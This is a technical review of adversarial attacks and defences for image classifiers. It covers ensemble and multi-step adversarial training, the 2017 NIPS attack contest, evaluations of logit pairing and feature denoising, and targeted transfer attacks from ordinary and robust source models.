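Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy, in which some of the training attacks are computed on other models. The developer first collects a few ordinary classifiers and keeps their weights fixed. For each batch, the developer picks either one of these or the network in training, computes the single-step attack on it, and replaces half of the images in the batch with the results. Masking the network's own gradients does not weaken an attack computed on a fixed model, so training can reduce the loss on those images only by making the network classify them correctly.

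This also resembles what the network will face from a transfer attacker, and Tramèr and colleagues adapt a theorem about learning from several sources of data to say how far the resemblance goes. With probability at least 1 − p,

| R_train − R_future | ≤ disc + 2R_N + O( √( ln(1/p) / N ) )

R_train is the average loss on the attacks in training, and R_future is the expected loss on a future attack. N is the number of training examples. R_N measures how flexible the family of networks is. Both R_N and the last term shrink towards zero as N grows, but more data does not reduce disc, the discrepancy between the training attacks and the future one. Disc is small if the future attack separates robust models from fragile ones in much the same way as the training attacks did. A developer therefore has a guarantee only against attacks that are not too different from the ones in training.

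Tramèr and colleagues kept three networks, Inception-v4 and two ResNets, out of training and used them as source models for five kinds of attack. The table gives error rates at 16/256, counting any wrong label as an error. The last column gives the worst result over all the transfer attacks.

| Attacked model | Training | No attack | White-box single step | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
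| Inception-v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception-v3 | Single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception-v3 | Ensemble, two fixed models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception-v3 | Ensemble, three fixed models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Single-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Ensemble, two fixed models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

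The best model, in the bottom row, lost about seven percentage points of accuracy to the strongest transfer attack. Adding a third fixed model to Inception-v3's training hardly helped against transfer attacks. Tramèr and colleagues infer that the benefit comes mainly from generating the training attacks on models other than the one being trained, and much less from using a variety of models. The defence offered no real protection against white-box attacks that used several steps or a random start.

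The transfer attacks in this test were weak by later standards. The strongest were single-step attacks, and attacking all three source models together did no better than attacking them one at a time. Momentum and random input changes soon made multi-step attacks transfer much better. By April 2020, according to the note, the best attack, which used the gradients that pass through a ResNet's skip connections, had cut the accuracy of the model in the bottom row from 73% to 22% at 16/255. Tramèr and colleagues also changed the claim in their abstract from "strong robustness" to black-box attacks to "stronger robustness". The weaker claim still holds, because ensemble training improved a model's accuracy against the newer attacks too. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) complain in *RobustBlack* that new black-box attacks are still usually tested against weak defences.

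### The contest of 2017

Tramèr and colleagues had chosen both the defence and the attacks. In 2017, Google Brain ran a contest at the NIPS machine-learning conference that tested defences against attacks by other teams, with a separate track for targeted attacks. Kurakin and colleagues report 65 final entries in the targeted track, 91 in the untargeted track and 107 defences.

Each team submitted a program, which the organisers ran on 5,000 secret images similar to those in ImageNet. Each attack received the images in batches of 100, along with the budget for the batch and, in the targeted track, a target class for each image. It had 500 seconds per batch and could not query the defences. The organisers clipped its output to the budget and ran every defence on the resulting images. A targeted attack scored a point each time a defence output the target class, and a defence scored a point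 for each correct label, whether or not the attack was targeted.

The TSAIL team won all three tracks. Its untargeted attack caused errors 78.2% of the time, averaged over the defences. Its targeted attack produced the target class 40.2% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the organisers' best baseline, a 20-step attack.

Targeted images hardly transferred at all in 2017, and the targeted success rate of 40% probably owes little to transfer. TSAIL's members write that they saw no transfer in their targeted attacks, so they attacked several publicly available models directly, hoping that the defenders had used them, as many had. Tramèr and colleagues had released their best model after the first practice round, and most of the top defences in the final round built on it. TSAIL's targeted attack gave this model two-thirds of the weight at a budget of 4/255 and used it as one of five sources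 at larger budgets. An attack on a defence that contained the released model was close to a white-box attack. Each of the 65 targeted attacks also failed to produce the target class even once against at least one defence.

The defences looked excellent on average and much worse against their most damaging attack:

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
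| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Tramèr and colleagues' model alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The averages make the defences look stronger than they were because they include all 145 attacks that ran without failing, however weak. That count is calculated from the raw scores.

TSAIL used a second network to clean each image before classification. The team trained it on 20,000 images altered by attacks on many models, so that a classifier's internal features for the cleaned image would match those for the original. Kurakin and colleagues class it with other image preprocessing methods, which can work against black-box attackers but have failed when the attacker knows about them. Both iyswim and Moraes randomly changed the image before passing it to Tramèr and colleagues' model. That model had come first in the opening practice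 round, with 95.3%, before its weights were public. Its score later fell to 77.3%, but the attacks and images also changed, so the loss of secrecy may not explain the whole fall. The 1.9% in the last column is what one would expect once attackers could compute the model's gradients.

### Multi-step training

Mądry and colleagues trained against multi-step PGD despite the extra computation, then compared white-box and transfer attacks on the same networks. The table gives accuracy under the strongest attack of each type. The budget was 0.3 (about 77 levels) on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

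| Source of the altered images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| The attacked model itself (white-box) | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| A separately trained copy, also adversarially trained | 95.7% | 64.2% |
| The same design with ordinary training | – | 85.6% |
| A different design | 95.4% | – |

White-box attacks now did the most damage, as expected when the gradients are informative. On CIFAR-10, attacks from an ordinarily trained source model lowered the defended model's accuracy by less than two percentage points, even though the two models had the same architecture. Attacks from an adversarially trained source model lowered it by 23 points. Mądry and colleagues also found that larger networks and stronger attacks in training both reduced transfer, and that the gradients of the source and attacked models were then less similar.

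All the transfer attacks in the table were untargeted. The one targeted attack in the comparison was a white-box attack on MNIST, and it left 92.7% of the images correctly labelled.

MNIST turned out to be a poor guide to harder tasks. Tramèr and colleagues point out that more than 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are fully black or fully white, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding every pixel to black or white therefore removes most of a perturbation of 0.3. With this step added, an ordinary network had at most 11.4% error under a white-box multi-step attack, making it about as robust as Mądry and colleagues' network. But when Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20 degrees before the attack, both networks' accuracy fell to 65%, although rotation alone caused less than 5% error.

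The CIFAR-10 result is the more informative of the two, though Mądry and colleagues themselves called it "still far from satisfactory". It did not show whether multi-step training would work on ImageNet.

### Two ImageNet defences, tested with longer attacks

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow thought that it would not, at least without help. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), they proposed training a network to give similar scores to an image and its attacked version. With z for the network's scores, the training loss for one image is

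L(θ, x, y) + λ · D( z(x), z(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the untouched image. D is a distance between the two sets of scores, weighted by λ. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow claimed the best accuracy yet against both white-box and black-box attacks. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box targeted attacks at 16/255, compared with 1.5% for Mądry and colleagues' method.

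*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) tested the released code and models at the same budget, with randomly chosen target classes. Raising the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation from 20 to 100 reduced accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, the attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the target class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

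Their plots of the loss around test images help explain the original figure. The loss surface around the defended network was sometimes bumpier than around an ordinary one, and the loss close to the image was lower. Gradient descent needed more steps to find adversarial examples on this surface but still found them, so a short attack made the network look more robust than it was. A follow-up paper, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), states this diagnosis in its title.

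The re-evaluation has two gaps. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from other, unreleased models. Engstrom and colleagues also tested only white-box attacks, so their experiment does not refute the claim about black-box attacks. It does make that claim hard to trust, given how gradient masking affected the earlier defences.

Later that year, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, showed that multi-step training could work on ImageNet after all. They had noticed that a perturbation which is tiny in the pixels grows as it passes through a network, until the internal feature maps respond strongly to parts of the image with nothing in them. They inserted four blocks into a ResNet-152 to suppress this noise. In the best version, each block replaces the feature x_i at one position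 with a weighted average over all positions j:

y_i = (1/C) · Σ w(x_i, x_j) · x_j

The weight w depends on the two features, and C rescales the sum. Averaging can also erase useful detail, so the block adds its output to the original features. Training determines how much the averaged version contributes.

Xie and colleagues trained the whole network on images attacked with 30 steps of PGD. They tested it with white-box targeted attacks at a budget of 16, again with random target classes. Accuracy was 55.7% after 10 attack steps and 42.6% after 2,000. This drop was substantial, but much smaller than the one for logit pairing.

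The denoising blocks added only 3.2 points of accuracy under the 10-step attack. The same ResNet-152 without them had 52.5%. Most of the gain over the 27.9% claimed for logit pairing came from Xie and colleagues' version of adversarial training and a different network.

Engstrom and colleagues had criticised logit pairing for training with targeted instead of untargeted attacks and for including the loss on untouched images, both of which depart from the min-max problem. Xie and colleagues also trained with targeted attacks, so that choice alone cannot explain why logit pairing failed. But they trained only on attacked images, so including untouched ones may have mattered more. No experiment here isolates the effect of untouched images from the other differences between the two defences.

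Both evaluations used random target classes, so the accuracy figures are probably higher than they would be under untargeted attacks or targeted attacks towards similar classes.

Xie and colleagues entered a defence that used feature denoising in the 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD), where it faced 48 attackers whose methods they did not know. An image counted only if the defence labelled it correctly under every attack, a much harsher rule than the averaging used in 2017. The entry came first with 50.6%, about ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up. No attacker can therefore have had a targeted success rate above 49.4%, and the true rates were probably far lower.

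Tramèr and colleagues accepted in their 2020 note that this work had superseded their own. They called the white-box robustness of Xie and colleagues' models "plausible and non-negligible", and described multi-step training as the state of the art against both white-box and black-box attacks.

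## How often do targeted attacks from ordinary source models succeed against adversarially trained ones?

Targeted attacks made on ordinary source models seldom succeed against an adversarially trained classifier at a perturbation budget of 16/255, the usual limit in transfer tests. They succeed much more often if the classifier was trained with an extremely small budget or if the attacker's budget is doubled. There is less evidence for the strongest current defences, because the main black-box tests of those models are untargeted.

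### Targeted attacks on lightly defended networks

Naseer and colleagues made the most detailed measurements. They tested their generators, each of which learns to add the features of one target class to any photograph, on four ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues had adversarially trained in 2020. They trained the generators on either one ordinary ResNet-50 or four ordinary ResNets with 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers. They used the same ten target classes and the same number of photographs as in their tests on undefended models, so each success rate is based on about half a million altered images.

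Two of the defended networks were trained on L-infinity attacks, with budgets of 0.5 and 1, and the other two on L2 attacks, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.5. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 attacker can change a few pixel values a lot or many values slightly.

Naseer and colleagues give these training budgets without units. The L-infinity budgets must be in levels out of 255, because a budget of 1 on a 0-to-1 scale would let the attacker turn any image into any other. The L2 budgets are probably on the 0-to-1 scale. In levels, a budget of 0.5 would be too small to change one pixel value by one level, and training against so small a change could hardly have had the effect seen here.

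The table gives targeted success rates. The networks in the first three rows had no adversarial training and are included for comparison. AugMix trains a network on mixtures of ordinary distortions. Stylised training uses photographs repainted in the style of artworks, so that the network relies more on shapes than on textures.

| Attacked model | One source, 16/255 | Four sources, 16/255 | One source, 32/255 | Four sources, 32/255 |
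|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50-2, ordinary training | 78.25% | 92.63% | – | – |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 73.09% | 88.79% | 78.66% | 89.96% |
| ResNet-50, stylised images only | 30.17% | 57.75% | 41.52% | 70.70% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial, L2 0.1 | 45.40% | 74.95% | 75.97% | 90.42% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial, L2 0.5 | 1.99% | 7.62% | 30.94% | 58.25% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial, L-infinity 0.5/255 | 4.63% | 14.23% | 46.82% | 70.22% |
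| ResNet-50, adversarial, L-infinity 1/255 | 0.56% | 1.24% | 16.35% | 34.21% |

At 16/255, the four-source generators fooled the ordinary Wide ResNet more than nine times in ten, but fooled the network trained at 1/255 only about once in 80. This difference is surprisingly large because the network had trained on changes of at most one level per pixel value, while the attack made changes of up to 16. Even a perfect solution to the min-max problem at 1/255 would not guarantee robustness to changes that large.

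Raising the perturbation budget used in training from 0.5/255 to 1/255 cut the success rate of the four-source attack at 16/255 from 14.23% to 1.24%. Training with an L2 budget of 0.1 gave little protection, and the attack succeeded 74.95% of the time. AugMix, a data augmentation method, gave even less protection, so varied training images alone don't explain the resistance of the adversarially trained networks that did resist the attack.

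The two norms are hard to compare. If the L2 budgets are on the scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet input changes each value by only a third of a level. The L-infinity budget of 0.5/255 allows a change of half a level to every value, yet the network trained with it was easier to fool, possibly because the L2 attacker could concentrate its changes on the pixels that mattered most.

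These tests favoured the attacker, because the source models always included an ordinary ResNet-50 and every defended network was also a ResNet-50. An attacker who does not know the defended network's design might do worse. But the success rate for a single target class can be much higher than the average over ten. Naseer and colleagues report that, against a VGG-16 trained on stylised images, the four-source generators succeeded 77.7% of the time with goose as the target class and 11.4% with French bulldog. If success rates against defended networks vary as much by class, an average of 14% could include some classes that the attacker reaches quite often.

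### What a larger budget does

Doubling the attack budget to 32/255 undid much of the protection. The success rate of the four-source generators rose from 14.23% to 70.22% on the network trained at 0.5/255, and from 1.24% to 34.21% on the one trained at 1/255. On the AugMix network, which they already fooled most of the time, it rose by just over one percentage point.

A linear classifier shows how the increase can be so steep. Its scores shift in proportion to the budget. Suppose the target class trails the leading class by between 5 and 9 points on most photographs. An attack that narrows the gap by 4.5 points at 16/255 will nearly always fail, but at 32/255 it narrows the gap by 9 points and nearly always succeeds. A deep network is not linear, but it also assigns the target label only when the target class outscores every other class, so an attack that rarely succeeds at one budget may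 still be close to working.

Attacks succeeded more often when the attack budget and the training budget both doubled. The four-source generators succeeded 14.23% of the time at 16/255 against the network trained at 0.5/255, and 34.21% of the time at 32/255 against the network trained at 1/255. The attack budget was 32 times the training budget in both cases. The single-source generators and two older kinds of generator show the same pattern, with success rates about three times as high in the second case. A developer who expects larger attacks may therefore have to raise the training budget more than proportionally.

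Changes of 32/255 are often easy to see, and researchers disagree about whether a test at that budget is fair.

### Longer and newer targeted attacks

Attacks that optimise each image separately did far worse than the generators. Naseer and colleagues ran eight of them from an ordinary ResNet-50, using 450 photographs for each of the ten target classes. Against the network trained at 0.5/255, the best attack succeeded 0.6% of the time at a budget of 16/255 and 4.7% at 32/255. But these attacks were weak by later standards. On undefended models, such attacks nearly matched the generators when Zhao, Liu and Larson ran them for 300 steps with the logit loss.

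Longer runs have not helped as much against adversarial training. Wang and colleagues tested nine targeted attacks that transform the image before each gradient calculation. They ran each for 300 steps at 16/255, again with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source model. Eight of the nine produced the target class on the benchmark's adversarially trained model for at most two images in 1,000 (0.2%). A model that picked labels at random would produce it for about one. L2T, one of the eight, succeeded 93.6% of the time on Visformer, an undefended transformer that borrows from convolutional designs.

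The ninth attack, OPS, has a reported success rate of 45.2% on the adversarially trained model, but this looks much more like an untargeted rate than a targeted one. OPS reached only 13.0% to 34.3% on the seven undefended models other than its source, so a targeted rate of 45.2% would mean it worked better on the defended model than on any of them. In the benchmark's untargeted tests, even very weak attacks leave the adversarially trained model with about 40% of its labels wrong, and most of these are presumably ordinary mistakes. The general formula that Wang and colleagues give for attack success also counts any wrong label. A targeted rate of 45.2% would be by far the best result against the defence at this budget and would change the answer to the question, but the figure should not be taken as evidence of a successful targeted attack unless someone reproduces it.

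### Untargeted attacks on stronger defences

The networks that Naseer and colleagues attacked were trained with perturbation budgets far below 4/255, the budget RobustBench uses to test ImageNet models. RobustBench is a public ranking of defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of mostly white-box attacks. Djilani and colleagues ran black-box attacks on nine models from this ranking.

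In the main experiments, every attack was untargeted and had a budget of 4/255. Djilani and colleagues used the same 5,000 ImageNet images as RobustBench and repeated the attacks with three random seeds. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's label for the image:

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

This differs slightly from the usual definition, which compares the new label with the correct one. A photograph that the model mislabels the same way before and after the attack no longer counts as a success, but one that it labels correctly only after the attack does, even though this is no use to an attacker.

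Ten of the attacks relied on transfer alone, and most of these used an ordinary Wide ResNet-50-2 as the source model. The other attacks also sent queries to the attacked model, so their results belong with the query attacks. The table gives untargeted success rates for four of the transfer attacks against an ordinary ResNet-50, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained Swin-L. Swin-L, a transformer with 197 million parameters, ranked highest of the nine defended models.

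| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50, 4/255 | Defended ResNet-50, 4/255 | Defended Swin-L, 4/255 | Ordinary ResNet-50, 16/255 | Defended ResNet-50, 16/255 | Defended Swin-L, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 57.77% | 1.68% | 0.56% | 88.79% | 11.24% | 3.43% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 71.31% | 2.20% | 0.85% | 94.55% | 13.11% | 4.46% |
| The same with gradient smoothing | 43.59% | 2.81% | 1.14% | 83.53% | 17.95% | 6.84% |
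| LGV | 90.11% | 2.92% | 1.03% | 99.66% | 15.45% | 4.84% |

LGV continues to train the source model at a high learning rate, saves its weights many times, and attacks the resulting collection of models. It was the most successful of the four attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50, but changed about one label in 100 on Swin-L at the same budget.

The ten transfer attacks each changed between 0.21% and 1.14% of Swin-L's labels at 4/255. Djilani and colleagues repeated nine of them with a different ordinary source model, Wide ResNet-101-2, and the range was 0.18% to 1.22%, so the low rates are not specific to one source model. At 16/255, attacks from the first source model changed 2.48% to 6.84% of labels, still far below the rates on the ordinary network.

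In their introduction, Djilani and colleagues say that adversarial training reduces LGV's success rate from 87.39% to 2.17%. Their detailed results show that the first figure is for an ordinary ResNet-50 and the second for a defended ResNet-18, so the two differ in network as well as training. For a defended ResNet-50, they report 1.33% in one comparison and 2.92% in another. The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion, since all three defended figures are below 3%.

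Running the smoothing attack for more steps did not help much either. At 16/255, going from 10 to 50 steps left its success rate at about 7% on Swin-L and raised it from 17.95% to 20.32% on the defended ResNet-50.

The attacks ranked differently on defended models. Gradient smoothing lowered the success rate on the ordinary ResNet-50, but the attack that used it was the best of the ten at 16/255 on eight of the nine defended models. Testing a defence with only the attack that works best on undefended networks may therefore overstate how well the defence works. This caution applies to the results above because Djilani and colleagues did not include L2T or other recent attacks, and the newest of their ten transfer attacks, LGV, dates from 2022.

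For eight of the nine defended models, higher robust accuracy generally went with better resistance to transfer, although the order among the best four was not consistent. The ninth combined an adversarially trained network with an ordinarily trained one. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 58.50%, only about one percentage point below Swin-L's. But the plain momentum attack changed 2.03% of its labels at 4/255, compared with 0.56% for Swin-L and 1.28% for a defended ResNet-18 whose robust accuracy was only 25.32%. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network made the combination more vulnerable, because it resembles the attacker's source model.

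### What untargeted results imply for a targeted attacker

Untargeted results can limit the success rate of targeted attacks in two ways, one much stricter than the other. The stricter limit applies only to a fixed set of altered images. On that set, the targeted success rate cannot exceed the untargeted one, provided the attacker never targets the label that the model already gives an image.

On Swin-L, the smoothing attack changed the labels of about 57 of 5,000 images (1.14%). No more than about 57 images could therefore have been classified as the attacker's target class, however the targets were chosen. With random targets, the number would probably have been zero, since each changed label could be any of 999 wrong classes.

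The attacker could also run all ten transfer attacks on each photograph and succeed if any of them worked. The ten success rates add up to 6.9%, so this attacker could change at most about 6.9% of Swin-L's labels at 4/255. The true share is probably much lower, because attacks on the same source model tend to fool the attacked model on the same images.

Neither figure is an upper bound on the success rate of an attack that makes new images. A targeted attacker uses a different loss, often runs for more steps, and may find changes that the untargeted attacks missed, so a targeted transfer attack might succeed against Swin-L more than 1.14% of the time.

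The limit that covers every attack comes from the best possible white-box one. Let T* be the share of images for which at least one change within the budget makes the model output the target class. Let R* be the true robust accuracy, the share that the model labels correctly under every allowed change. Then

targeted success of any attack ≤ T* ≤ 1 − R*

The first inequality holds because a black-box attacker's image must also be within the budget, and a white-box attacker with unlimited computing time could find the same image. The second holds because robust accuracy limits every targeted attack.

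Measured robust accuracy can overstate R*, so the ceiling calculated from it may be too low. Swin-L's measured robust accuracy at 4/255 is 59.56%, which gives an estimated ceiling of 40.44% on targeted success. If a stronger attack lowered the measured accuracy to 55%, the estimated ceiling would rise to 45%.

Past revisions of this kind have been much larger, as when longer attacks broke adversarial logit pairing. AutoAttack is far more thorough than the short attack that had made logit pairing look robust, so a drop that large is unlikely for Swin-L, though 40.44% is still only an estimate.

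The estimate also probably far overstates a black-box attacker's success. It includes photographs that Swin-L mislabels without any attack, and it counts every wrong label, most of which are not the target class. Most of the attackers in the measurement could also see the model's weights. AutoAttack changed 25.98% of Swin-L's labels, more than 20 times as many as the best of the ten transfer attacks. Many image changes within the budget can therefore fool Swin-L, but attacks on ordinary source models hardly ever find them.

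Targeted attacks can succeed far less often than untargeted ones against an adversarially trained model. In the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues tested untargeted and targeted versions of L2T, both using ResNet-50 as the source model and a perturbation limit of 16/255. Against the ordinary Swin transformer, the untargeted version succeeded 86.4% of the time and the targeted version 84.3%. Against the adversarially trained model, the rates were 48.6% and 0.2%. The model's ordinary mistakes probably account for about 40 points of the 48.6%, so the attack itself added perhaps nine. The targeted attack ran for 300 steps and the untargeted one for only 10, so extra computation did not make up for the harder goal.

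### Missing tests of the strongest defences

A direct test would run long targeted attacks, using several source models and the newest methods, against the leading models on RobustBench. Djilani and colleagues ran only untargeted attacks on those models. Naseer and colleagues ran targeted attacks, but only on ResNet-50s with small training budgets, and Wang and colleagues included only one adversarially trained model. BlackboxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, covers targeted attacks and some adversarially trained models, but Djilani and colleagues say it does not examine how black-box attacks fare against the most recent defences.

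Attacks from ordinary source models would probably have a targeted success rate well below 1% against Swin-L at 4/255. The four-source generators reached only 1.24% at 16/255 against the ResNet-50 trained at 1/255, and Swin-L should be harder to fool because it resists white-box changes of 4/255 on more than half of all images. This is an extrapolation across different networks, training methods and budgets, and an adversarially trained source model is a more serious threat.

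The gap is wider for CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with a written description of each class. Djilani and colleagues did not test CLIP or other large general-purpose models, and said research on making such models robust was still at an early stage. Results from ImageNet classifiers may not carry over to CLIP, because it learns from captions and its user can change the list of classes, and so the possible targets, without retraining.

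## Why does the defence work, and does a robust source model get past it?

The usual explanation is that these attacks fail because ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers rely on different patterns in the image. If so, an attacker should do better with an adversarially trained source model. Several experiments confirm this, but most such attacks on the strongest defences still fail.

### Robust and non-robust features

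A feature is a pattern that a network measures in an image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features, which predict the correct label well but can be erased or reversed by a tiny change to the image. These features occur in real photographs, although people cannot make sense of them. Robust features, such as the shape of a cat's ears, survive small changes.

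Two averages make the distinction precise. Suppose there are only two classes, with y = +1 for cat and y = −1 for truck, and let f(x) measure how strongly a feature appears in image x. The feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

and it is also robust if

E[ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

For example, a faint texture might have an average strength of +1 in cat photographs and −1 in truck photographs. If an attacker can shift it by 3 within the budget, the first average is 1 and the second is 1 − 3 = −2, so the texture is useful but not robust. Ear shape might have the same average strengths, but if the attacker can shift it by only 0.2, the second average is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so it is robust.

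Ordinary training gives weight to both features because both reduce the loss. In adversarial training, the attack on each batch changes the texture to mislead the network, so relying on texture raises the loss and the training updates reduce its weight.

To test whether non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that look mislabelled to a person. They altered a photograph of a dog, for example, until an ordinary network labelled it a cat, then added it to a new training set with the label "cat". A second network trained only on such images classified unaltered photographs well, so it must have learned what a cat looks like from the perturbations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of this experiment. In one, the target classes were random, so the visible shapes gave no information about the label. In the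 other, the visible shapes consistently indicated a different class from the label, and the network still learned the non-robust features.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which they made a training set that kept only robust features. A network trained on it in the ordinary way was fairly robust.

The experiments suggest that targeted attacks can transfer between ordinary networks because these networks learn some of the same non-robust features. Raising an ordinary source model's truck score mostly adds non-robust features of trucks to the image, so another ordinary network that has learned some of them may also output "truck". An adversarially trained network gives those features little weight, so its scores hardly change.

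### How much of the change carries over

A short calculation separates the two things that this explanation depends on. Let m(x) be the attacked model's target margin, the score of the target class minus the highest score of any other class. A targeted attack succeeds when the margin becomes positive. For a small change δ,

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + δ · ∇m(x)

The last term is a dot product, the same kind of sum as in the earlier linear classifier, with the margin's gradient in place of the weight differences.

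A transfer attacker does not know ∇m and uses the source model's gradient g instead. If the attacker takes one step of the full budget in the direction of its signs, then δ = ε · sign(g) and

δ · ∇m(x) = ε · ‖∇m(x)‖₁ · a

The number a measures how well the signs of the two gradients agree, with more weight on the pixel values that matter most to the attacked model. It is 1 if the signs agree everywhere, which is the white-box case, and close to 0 if the gradients are unrelated. The attack therefore shifts the margin by the product of the budget, the size of the attacked model's gradient, and a.

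The table applies this to three invented cases at a budget of 16/255. The gap is how many points the target class trails by at the start.

| Source model | Attacked model | Gap | Gradient size | Agreement a | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 4 | 100 | 0.7 | 4.4 | Target class |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Failure |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 2 | 40 | 0.85 | 2.1 | Target class |

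The attack in the second row fails mainly because the gradients hardly agree. Gradient size also matters. With an agreement of 0.7, which was enough against the ordinary model, the attack in the third row would shift the margin by only 1.8 and fail. But gradient size matters only relative to the gap, because halving all of a network's scores would halve both the gradients and the gap and leave every label unchanged.

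For a deep network the formula is only approximate, because the gradient changes along the way.

Measurements on real networks fit both parts of the calculation. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that adversarially trained classifiers had many more near-zero gradient values than ordinary ones. The pixels that still mattered lay mostly on the object in the photograph, even in networks with different designs, whereas ordinary networks gave noisy gradient maps that hardly matched one another. Djilani and colleagues compared several source and attacked models on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that the gradients of adversarially trained models were closer in direction to one another than to those of ordinary models, again across very different designs. Both teams used the gradient of the loss for the correct class, so their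 results are only indirect evidence about the margin of a chosen wrong class.

### Source models with graded robustness

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested the prediction with targeted attacks. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, and randomly assigned each class as the target for exactly one photograph. They ran each attack for 300 steps with the logit loss, random input changes, smoothing and momentum.

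The source models were ten ResNet-50s of varying robustness, one trained normally and nine trained adversarially with L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. Assuming again that pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 spread evenly over an image changes each pixel value by less than a tenth of a level, and a budget of 3 changes it by about two levels.

Springer and colleagues attacked five networks adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3: DenseNet-161, VGG-16, MobileNetV2, ResNeXt-50 and ShuffleNetV2. They tried attack budgets of 8, 12, 16 and 24 levels. Images made on the ordinary ResNet-50 did not transfer to any of these networks, although the changes were much larger than those used in the networks' training. The targeted success rate rose substantially as the source model became more robust. Springer and colleagues report the rates only in a graph, so the size of the rise is less clear than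 its direction.

This is the most direct evidence that a robust source model helps a black-box targeted attacker get past adversarial training. Its main weakness is that the defences are old. Djilani and colleagues note that the robust ResNet-50s in this study count as only slightly robust by later standards, and the five attacked networks also had plain adversarial training.

Undefended networks gave a different pattern. The table shows targeted success rates for the logit loss at 16/255, with three of the source models.

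| Attacked model (undefended) | Ordinary source | Source trained at L2 0.1 | Source trained at L2 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The model trained with a budget of 0.1 was the best source for attacks on convolutional networks. The same budget gave a ResNet-50 little protection in the tests by Naseer and colleagues, so a model can be a very effective source for attacks even if it defends poorly against them. The more robust source worked better against the two transformers, ViT and CLIP.

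Switching to a slightly robust source also helped more than switching to a better loss. The older cross-entropy loss with the source trained at 0.1 did better than the logit loss with an ordinary source on all ten undefended networks for which Springer and colleagues list results. With the source trained at 1, cross-entropy beat the logit loss on seven of the eight convolutional networks, so the advantage of the logit loss depends on the source model.

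### Why slight robustness helps

Springer and colleagues suspected that a slightly robust network shares features with many other networks. To test this, they altered one photograph so that its features in the source model's last feature layer nearly matched those of a quite different photograph. They then gave both images to a second network. If the two networks rely on similar features, the second should respond similarly to both images.

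They paired each of ten target photographs with 990 starting photographs, which made 9,900 pairs for each source model, and allowed changes of up to 16/255. They compared the two responses using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of feature values point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The table gives the averages for four undefended networks.

| Second network | Ordinary source | L2 0.1 | L2 0.5 | L2 1 | L2 3 | L2 5 |
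|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.383 | 0.333 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.226 | 0.202 | 0.112 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.120 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.581 | 0.566 |

Similarity rises when the source is made slightly robust and falls again as it becomes very robust. It peaks at roughly the same training budgets as the targeted success rate, and again at larger budgets for the transformers. Springer and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks share surprisingly few features, and that a targeted image from an ordinary source succeeds by disturbing a few very fragile ones. They think a slightly robust network has dropped the features peculiar to itself but kept those that other networks use, while a very robust network has also dropped many of the shared non-robust features.

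The matching peaks support this explanation but do not prove it, because another effect of adversarial training could raise both measures. All the second networks were undefended, so the test does not show which features two adversarially trained networks share.

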